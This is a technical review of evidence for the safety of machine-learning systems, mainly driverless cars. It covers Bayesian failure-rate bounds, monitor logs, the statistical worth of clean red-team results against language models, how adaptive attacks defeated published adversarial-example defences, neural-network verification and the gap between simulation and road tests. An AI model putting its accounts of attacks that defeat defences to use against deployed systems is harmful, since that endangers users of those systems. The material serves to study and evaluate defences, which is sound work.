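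Conservative Bayesian inference requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this figure". Of all the distributions that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's question. If the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, the car needs only 69 million death-free miles instead of 275 million.

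The saving comes almost entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. That is odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. If the car isn't 100 times safer than human drivers, the worst case is that it is only just worse than they are, because that kind of inadequate car is the hardest to detect. It would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with 99% for the very safe car. That difference is enough to double the odds, but a test that an inadequate car would pass almost half the time is weak evidence on its own.

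An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than under the ordinary formula. The two methods require about the same mileage when the assessor starts out about 50% confident. No number of failure-free miles will support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the assessor's prior includes no belief about anything beyond that.

The source of the 90% is therefore crucial. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, stops the car in an emergency, and can be verified by conventional methods. Developers would also look at how often similar subsystems, verified in the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. This approach is sensible for failures that a simple subsystem can detect, which usually don't include missed pedestrians.

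Littlewood and Strigini had already objected that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, which software developers can rarely provide. Under their formula for learning from past projects, an observer who knows only that all n previous projects succeeded should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the developer would need eight earlier cars, built by the same methods, that all turned out to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Showing this for one of them through test driving alone would take about 27 billion death-free miles. A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the developer has strong evidence of another kind to support it.

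The same prior makes a death count much more heavily against a car. A car that has had one death needs about 435 million miles in total to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers under the ordinary formula, and about 1.6 billion under Zhao and colleagues' formula. Their prior allows for a good car being nearly perfect, with as little as one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death in such a car would be so unlikely that, if one happens, it is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

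Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst-case distribution changes with the claim, the statistical model and the observations. Someone who reuses the worst case for one claim, such as a limit on the failure rate, to assess another, such as the chance of a year without failures, can be too optimistic.

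### Records that mix misses with false alarms

The level of detail in the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) analyses a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a driverless car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can intervene when there is no danger (a false positive) or allow a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). The probabilities of these two errors, P and Q, are unknown, and the safety claim puts a limit on P + Q. A detailed log counts the two kinds of error separately, while a coarse log gives only their total.

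If the monitor never fails, both logs contain the same information and lead to the same conclusion. They differ after one failure. In the example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. After roughly 900 billion decisions without a failure, the assessor is 95% confident in a slightly looser limit. A single failure then lowers that confidence.

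| What the assessor knows about the failure | Further clean decisions needed to return to 95% |
|---|---|
| Only that one occurred | About 10 billion |
| Its type, with a minimum probability assumed for each type | About 10 trillion |
| Its type, with a minimum assumed only for the total | No number is enough |

The extra detail in the log makes the assessor more doubtful. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. With the coarse log, the assessor compares a good monitor, which fails almost as often as the target allows, with a bad one that fails slightly more often. Either could easily produce one failure, so the assessor's confidence changes little. With the detailed log, the assessor also has to consider a good monitor whose failures are nearly all misses. A false alarm from that monitor would be extremely unlikely, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If nothing rules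 out a good monitor that never makes false alarms, a single false alarm permanently destroys the assessor's confidence.

The coarse analysis leaves out this possibility, so its "worst case" is too optimistic. If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of types that fits the total number of failures and using the lowest. With two failures, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, and one of each.

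Recording the types would be better still, but false alarms are hard to identify. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the log doesn't show whether there would have been one without the braking, so engineers have to reconstruct what the car and everyone around it would have done.

Salako and Muhammad chose their targets for illustration, and a real assessor would often have some reason to expect a good monitor to make both kinds of error. Their example is therefore best read as a warning about the method rather than an estimate for any real car. The example also assumes that decisions are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about this, confidence rose at first as error-free decisions accumulated but eventually fell, because a very long run without errors may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

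### What a clean red-team result is worth

Red-team testers try to get a language model to produce harmful output, for example by asking for help with a weapon, and developers often report that none of the attempts worked. In July 2026, Kaur applied the same mathematics to these results, using AdvBench, a public set of 520 test prompts, as an example. If none of the 520 prompts produces harmful output, the result supports a harm rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174 prompts like those in the test.

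Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change an assessor's mind. The measure is a likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of the result from a worse model with its chance from a better one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − worse rate) / (1 − better rate)]ⁿ

The table compares a model with the stated harm rate to one with half that rate and gives the ratios as odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more the result favours the model with the lower harm rate.

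| Harm rate of the worse model | No harmful output in 520 prompts | One harmful output in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 for the better model | 7 to 1 for the better model |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the better model | 1.5 to 1 for the worse model |

If the worse model's harm rate is 1%, it would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a clean result would be surprising. Even one harmful output would be fewer than expected and would still favour the better model. If the rate is 0.1%, the worse model would produce a clean result 59% of the time. After a clean result, an assessor who started undecided should be 93% confident of having tested the better model at the 1% rate, but only 56% confident at the 0.1% rate. Neither figure shows that the better model is safe enough, because half of an unacceptable harm rate may still be unacceptable.

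How much evidence an assessor needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, an assessor who starts out undecided should require odds of 100 to 1 that the model is safe. Reaching those odds takes 915 prompts with no harmful response at a harm rate of 1%, but about 92,000 at 0.01%. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

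Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts, but only if their attacks succeed more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by 9. Getting equally strong evidence from fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts.

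Now suppose the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because the graders count harmless chemistry answers as dangerous. A failed campaign then shifts the odds by only 1.5 to 1, and five independent failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If the success rate is 90% for both kinds of model, a failure doesn't shift the odds at all. All these campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone isn't enough to determine how much a failure shifts the odds.

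Kaur invented these rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the rate for unsafe models, testers must run the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often have such a model, but they almost never publish the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because testers would first have to establish that a model is acceptable.

Testers can also overcount their trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the previous answers, has run one campaign rather than 100 independent trials. A second campaign would require a different tester to start from scratch.

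As with the driving logs, missing detail can make the results hard to use. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early language model, covered 328 prompts with five responses to each. On four of the prompts, at least one response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates with 95% confidence that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts of this kind would draw such a response. The rate per response would be more relevant to users, but nobody can calculate it because the report doesn't give the number of responses that scored this way.

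### Failures that a fixture can't reveal

All these bounds apply only to failures that the test can reveal. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a fixture presents demands in the same proportions as the field but reveals only a fraction d of the failures that would happen there. A simulator might leave out dirty lenses, for instance, or the program that marks the answers might overlook some errors. If the component fails in the field at a rate of p, the fixture shows failures at a rate of only d × p. After n clean tests, the rule of three limits d × p to about 3/n, so the bound on the field failure rate is:

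p < 3 / (n × d)

With 30,000 clean tests and d = 0.2, the bound is 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that the tests seem to support. The developer would need 150,000 clean tests to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

The developer also has to estimate d, for example by recreating known field failures in the fixture and counting how many of them appear. If two out of ten do, the best estimate is 0.2, but with so few cases the true value could be as low as 0.04. At that value, the 30,000 clean tests would support a failure-rate limit of only about 1 in 400. More tests in the same fixture wouldn't make the estimate of d more precise, but more field failures would. The developer of a new component has none, so they would have to use failures from similar systems and explain why those systems are similar enough.

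## Worst-case evidence: adaptive testing and mathematical proof

A failure rate describes how a component performs on inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between programs that either find an input that makes a network go wrong or prove that none exists. One task uses three networks that classify German traffic signs, the best of which gets 96% of its test images right. For each network, the task's designers picked three photographs and set five limits on how far any pixel value could move, from 1 to 15 on a scale that normally runs to 255. In 36 of these 45 cases, the winning program found a change within the limit that made the network misread the sign. Nine photographs are a small sample, but this result could not have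 been predicted from the 96% accuracy.

Searches like this find failures that random testing misses because a network computes its answer with ordinary arithmetic. Software can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the answer, move every pixel slightly in the most harmful direction, and repeat. Random noise of the same size almost never matches this pattern of changes.

### What a fixed set of attacks measures

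Many developers test their defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. Fixed sets are good at exposing careless claims. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, notes that when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 published models, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

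But a model that survives AutoAttack has withstood only four particular attacks. Talluri also describes a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Some defences happen to benefit from how the standard attacks choose their target. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) discusses defences that add spare "dummy" classes to the network's possible answers. The standard attacks aim for any class other than the correct one, so they settle on a dummy class, which is harmless. An attack aimed at a real wrong class might have worked, so the test overestimates the defence.

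An average over several attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because a real attacker will use whichever one works. In a benchmark that Talluri summarises, researchers tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When they counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

### How published defences failed

The alternative is adaptive testing, in which the tester knows the defence and designs the test to defeat it. Researchers learned its value through a series of embarrassing failures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting manipulated images.

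In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied mainly on disrupting the attacker's calculation of the direction in which to change an image. They added rounding, randomness or long chains of processing, which made the computed direction missing, wrong or too noisy to follow. Images that fooled the network still existed, and attackers could find them by estimating the direction another way. Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of these defences and partly defeated the seventh. They couldn't weaken the claims for the remaining two, which both used adversarial training, in which developers train the network on manipulated images.

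The original developers had attacked their own defences, but not hard enough. One team resized and padded each image at random and reported 33% accuracy under its strongest attack. It dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell to zero. Another team combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The true figure was at most 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone, so the new encoding had made the network easier to fool.

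By 2020 almost every new defence came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 of the newer defences they examined, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. But it shows that a developer's claim to have tested against adaptive attacks is weak evidence on its own.

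The pattern has continued with several recent defences that use an image generator to clean each picture before the network classifies it. Talluri reports that two groups independently traced most of these defences' apparent protection to faulty attack calculations and too few random trials. As of May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds no defence that combines scale, proof and practical robustness. Adversarial training still works, but it takes a lot of computation for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and gives little protection against kinds of attack not used in training.

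Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but this is becoming less certain. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, one AI agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real code. Another agent broke 21% of those in real code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so developers shouldn't rely on an attack being too laborious for anyone to try.

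### What makes an adaptive test credible

An adaptive test can support a claim of robustness only by failing to find an attack, but incompetent testers also fail to find attacks. An assessor therefore needs some way to tell a strong defence from a weak test.

The developer should start with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and by how much. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, against an attacker with full access to the model. The limits must also be realistic. Someone who wants to fool a pedestrian detector usually can't edit the camera's pixels but can wear a printed jacket or put up a poster. A test limited to tiny pixel changes would not cover that attacker, however precisely it was specified.

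Testers should know everything about the defence, including its code and weights, unless the developer has a good reason to expect that some part will stay secret. Even then, Athalye and colleagues think the attacker should at least know the model's design and training method and be able to send it inputs. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the model more robust.

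Next, the tester has to show that the attack works. Athalye and colleagues suggest several checks:

- With no limit on the size of the change, the attack should succeed on every image, since it could replace the image entirely.
- Raising the limit should raise the success rate.
- An attack that uses the model's internals should do at least as well as one that doesn't.
- Random guessing shouldn't find harmful images that the attack missed.

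If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably stuck, and its failure is not evidence for the defence.

When a model is tested with several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack makes the model misclassify half of the images and another makes it misclassify the other half. The model's accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but zero if an attacker can choose the more effective attack for each image.

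Finally, testers should disclose their effort. Earlier papers tended to describe only the attack that worked, so Tramèr and colleagues set out their whole process for each defence, from the first reading of the paper to the final attack. When an attack fails, an assessor likewise needs to know who tried, for how long, with how much computing power, and which ideas they abandoned. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that many published tests use mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. If the developer changes the defence after the test, the testers have to attack the new version. All of this is harder for language models, where *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers often outperform automated ones.

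### Proving that no bad input exists

A mathematical proof can end the search. The usual property to prove is local robustness, which means that no input within a distance ε of a given input x changes the network's output:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Testers can't establish this by trying every case. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are more than 10^1,465 possible images.

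A verifier is a program that checks a property for all allowed inputs at once. It either finds an input that breaks the property, proves that there is none, or runs out of time. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The verifier uses the allowed range of each input to calculate the range of each sum. For example, if x and y both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then x − y + 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A unit with that sum always outputs it, so the verifier can treat the unit as plain addition. But x − y lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a unit with that sum could output either the sum or zero, and the verifier may have to examine the two cases separately.

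The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

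Earlier developers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the encounters were independent and none had ended in failure, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 500,000 for encounters like those simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead set out to prove ten properties of the networks. Each network has 300 units with two possible states, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations. But their verifier often had to split only about a tenth of the units into cases before the ranges of possible values determined the states of the rest.

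The team proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on the other four. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow, was false for 35 networks. They violated it because they tend to repeat their previous advice. The team reports that this behavior was acceptable, so the verifier's counterexamples exposed a fault in the stated property.

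These properties are more useful than local robustness because they cover whole regions of encounters and describe what the aircraft should do. Engineers could write them because each input is a physical quantity. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for the pixels in an image of a pedestrian, so for cameras developers usually prove only that the output stays the same for images close to particular photographs.

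### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for networks that were too large for verifiers when the method first appeared. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and uses the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, most of the noisy copies could also have come from the original, so the share of copies that get each answer can change only by a limited amount. Earlier researchers had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee that these shares alone can support.

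Suppose the network gives the leading answer on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies and any other answer on at most p_B. The vote can't change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two converted values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

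The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one value by 163 levels out of 255, or 100 values by 16 levels each. A change spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical test photograph would have to stay below half a level per value. Fog that changed every value by 30 levels would move the image a distance of about 46, roughly 70 times the guaranteed radius.

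On test photographs from ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of images. It was right on 67% when no guarantee was required. Each guarantee took 110 seconds to compute from 100,000 noisy copies. Because the vote shares are estimated from a sample, each guarantee had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A quick answer from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, in which a car moving at 16 metres per second travels 2.4 metres. Newer hardware is faster, but a car still couldn't easily compute a full guarantee for every frame.

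The 49% is also an average over test images. Each guarantee covers the worst case near one photograph, and the share of images on the road that would qualify for a guarantee has to be estimated from a sample, with all the difficulties of sampling.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes per query. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

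| Task | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, about 13,000 parameters per network | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Large image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The programs could handle a network of 138 million parameters because it uses simple operations and some of the queries changed only a single pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they use the more complicated operations found in most recent AI models. Their designers had reduced the number of layers to make them easier to verify, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 queries unresolved.

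Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their ordinary accuracy. One such network in the competition classifies 84% of small test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct for 66% when each pixel value changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57% and 35%.

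### Where the proof stops

A proof covers only the set of inputs in its statement, which may be far from the variation that matters. One competition task, MetaRoom, covers a physical change, the movement of a robot's camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera shakes on a moving robot. Attackers can also choose a change outside the set, such as a sticker or a rotation. *Position* (2025), a position paper on certified defences, points out that an attacker needs only one kind of attack that the defence doesn't cover.

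The model in the proof may also differ from the one in the product. Verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, while computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. When a network's scores for two answers are nearly equal, that difference can change the output. The competition's organisers specify the exact software version used to check each counterexample and acknowledge that borderline cases may come out differently elsewhere. Developers who compress the weights to fit the car's computer have to repeat the proof as well as the tests.

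Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and another program gave 955, partly because of a last-minute error in how it wrote out its counterexamples. A false counterexample is easy to catch, because anyone can run the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks. The designers of the transformer task had removed most images with a known counterexample, so it is unclear from the results whether ACT's extra proofs are sound.

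To reduce this risk, some competition tasks have answers that the designers know in advance, including hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. Talluri reports that an earlier test of this kind revealed bugs in three established verifiers. The organisers also eventually want every program to output its proof in a form that separate software can check. Such checks matter more as AI starts to write the verifiers. Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave no wrong answers in the main track, but this good record is still only test evidence about the verifier.

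Even with these limits, a proof can establish more than an unsuccessful attack, which, as Cohen and colleagues point out, shows only that this particular attack found nothing. A sound proof about ACAS Xu shows that no combination of distance, angle and speed in the region it covers makes the network give the forbidden advice, so nobody has to search that region again. Testers can instead check the proof's assumptions, such as whether the sensors measure the other aircraft's position accurately and whether an aircraft that follows the advice turns quickly enough to avoid a collision.

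## Simulation and how far its results carry over to the road

Developers have to run the whole system to find out whether a car's brakes respond in time or its camera works in low sun, because a proof about a network can't show either. They do much of this testing in simulators, since track tests are slow and expensive. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving car against a pedestrian dummy at a closed site in California. About eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on about 25 runs. The team had already simulated 1,294 versions of the same encounter, which would have taken more than 200 hours on the track.

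A simulator lets testers stage rare or dangerous situations safely and repeat them. But every simulated test relies on models of the road, traffic, sensors and car, and none of these models is exact. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two errors that can arise when a simulator differs from the real world. If the simulated world is easier, the system passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives developers false confidence. The simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that wouldn't happen on the road, and developers may spend weeks investigating them. Requiring a wider safety margin in simulation can reduce false confidence, but it usually brings more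 false alarms.

### Which parts of a test are real

Engineers usually describe a simulated test by what they put "in the loop", meaning the part whose actions affect the inputs it receives next. In model-in-the-loop testing, both the driving logic and its surroundings are mathematical models. In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual driving software controls a simulated car, as in SMIRK's braking tests. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts, such as the car's control computer, and feeds them simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car responds to surroundings that are partly or wholly virtual. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries. Eight of the nine described working through stages like these.

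The loop matters because small errors can build up. If a detector finds a pedestrian a few frames late, the car brakes late, and the pedestrian is closer in the next image. A test on recorded images can't reproduce this, because the recording stays the same whatever the software does.

Labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" are not precise enough for a safety argument. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) uses that label for tests of a real car on a real road, which most engineers would call physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore divide a test into six parts, each of which can be real, simulated or a mixture.

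| Part of the test | What it includes | How a simulator might get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road and the weather | A slope is missing |
| Actors | Other vehicles and people | Pedestrians never change their minds |
| Perception | The sensors and their data | The camera image is too clean |
| Localisation | The car's estimate of its own position | The position is always exact |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and the car's motion | The brakes respond instantly |
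| Control | The driving software and its computer | The computer is faster than the car's |

AD-VILS, a vehicle-in-the-loop platform, uses a real car with real positioning and a real control computer, but simulates the traffic and the sensor data. A test on this platform can provide good evidence of how the car brakes after the system detects a person, but very little evidence that a real camera would have detected that person.

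### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues screened 4,195 publications for their survey and found 235 that measured the reality gap in driving tests or tried to reduce it. Of these, 179 tried to reduce it, for instance with more realistic images or better traffic models. Nearly all of the 235 publications (222) reported some kind of check on their results, but what they checked varied widely.

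| What the studies compared | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies covered more than one of these four, and only three covered all of them. This is a problem because a difference between simulation and reality matters to a safety argument only if it changes the car's behaviour in a way that turns a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies had traced a difference through the car's behaviour to the test result.

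The same gap between simulated and real performance can change the result of one test but not another. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt. If a detector recognised a stop sign from 60 metres away in simulation but from only 45 metres away on a real road, the car would stop in time in both cases on dry asphalt. On wet asphalt, it would stop in time in simulation but overrun the real sign by about six metres. A developer who knew only that the detection distances differed by 15 metres could not tell which of these results to expect.

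Many of the 235 studies also lacked a physical test to compare with. The reference for the comparison was entirely real in 55 studies, 50 of which involved experiments with physical vehicles or hardware. It was entirely simulated in 14 studies, and another 40 had no reference. Outsiders can rarely check the results, because 188 studies released no code, data or other material. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work since 2018, so car companies may know more about their own simulators than appears in it.

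### Running the same tests in simulation and on a track

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same tests in both. Fremont and colleagues built a digital copy of their test site and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. They counted a simulation as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of cases. They then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track with a real car and a dummy.

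| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was good at finding dangerous cases but gave much weaker evidence of safety. The two cases it flagged as dangerous produced five unsafe runs in a single day on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. One of the 15 track runs of "safe" cases was also unsafe. Even if those runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 28%. The exception was serious because the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, after staying at least 5.85 metres away in simulation.

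Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove this effect, the team took the timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times with them. They then measured the worst mismatch between the car's paths, counting one second of delay as one metre of distance. It averaged between 5 and 11 between the track and the simulator, and between 1 and 4 between identical simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

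Stocco and colleagues compared many more runs, but with a car one-sixteenth of normal size on an 11-metre indoor track. They copied the track into a simulator and matched the camera, speed and steering range. They trained three types of neural network to keep the car in its lane, with one version of each trained on simulated images and another on real ones. All six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The team then degraded the images during driving in 19 ways, such as adding blur, fog or noise, each at five strengths.

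The simulator predicted fairly accurately how often the cars would leave the road, but it underestimated how often they would fail to recover. The simulated cars left the road in 197 of 285 laps and the physical cars in 206, but the physical cars failed to recover in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancelled out in the total. Changes to brightness, contrast and colour caused failures in 38 of 45 physical laps but only 27 of 45 simulated ones, while reduced image quality caused failures in 10 physical laps and 15 simulated ones. A developer who checked only the total would have missed that the simulator seriously underestimated the effect of poor lighting.

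Deliberate attacks caused more failures in simulation than on the physical cars. Stocco and colleagues calculated a fixed pattern to push the steering to one side, then added it to every image. The simulated cars failed in 32 of 36 laps and the physical ones in 22. One type of network failed in eight of its 12 simulated laps and none of its physical ones. They think that the noise and variety of real images made the pattern less effective.

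Individual steering commands did not predict any of these results. In normal driving, the distribution of commands was statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars, but their positions in the lane still differed, perhaps because of delays in the physical steering. An important weakness of the experiment is that the two cars used networks trained on different images, so some of the differences may come from the training rather than the test environment.

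### Finding the part that causes the gap

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this weakness by running the same driving software in every kind of test. They used a similar small car and two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images and was trained only on real ones. The other had separate modules for finding obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and following it.

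Both systems were run in a full simulation, in a real car with simulated sensor data, in mixed reality and in fully physical tests. In mixed reality, a real car drives with its real sensors, and software inserts virtual objects into the sensor data. Neither system failed on an easy course in any setting. The table gives the number of failed runs on a harder course, which had obstacles on and just after a bend, and in a room new to the camera network.

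| System and course | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

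On the harder course, the same simulator predicted too many failures for the camera network and too few for the depth-sensor system. In the new room, it predicted too few for the camera network. No single safety margin could correct both kinds of error, because a margin wide enough to expose the missing failures would make the overprediction worse. Developers therefore can't assume that a simulator that was accurate for one driving system will be accurate for another without checking it again.

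The experiment also showed that the simulated images were at fault. The simulated car's motion was inaccurate too. It travelled 30% too far under the same throttle commands, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. Using a real car almost eliminated these errors, but the camera network still failed all five runs on simulated images and succeeded only when the images were mostly real. On a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and the mixed images scored 0.93.

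For the depth-sensor system, the team bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight runs then succeeded, both in simulation and physically. The physical failures had therefore come from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

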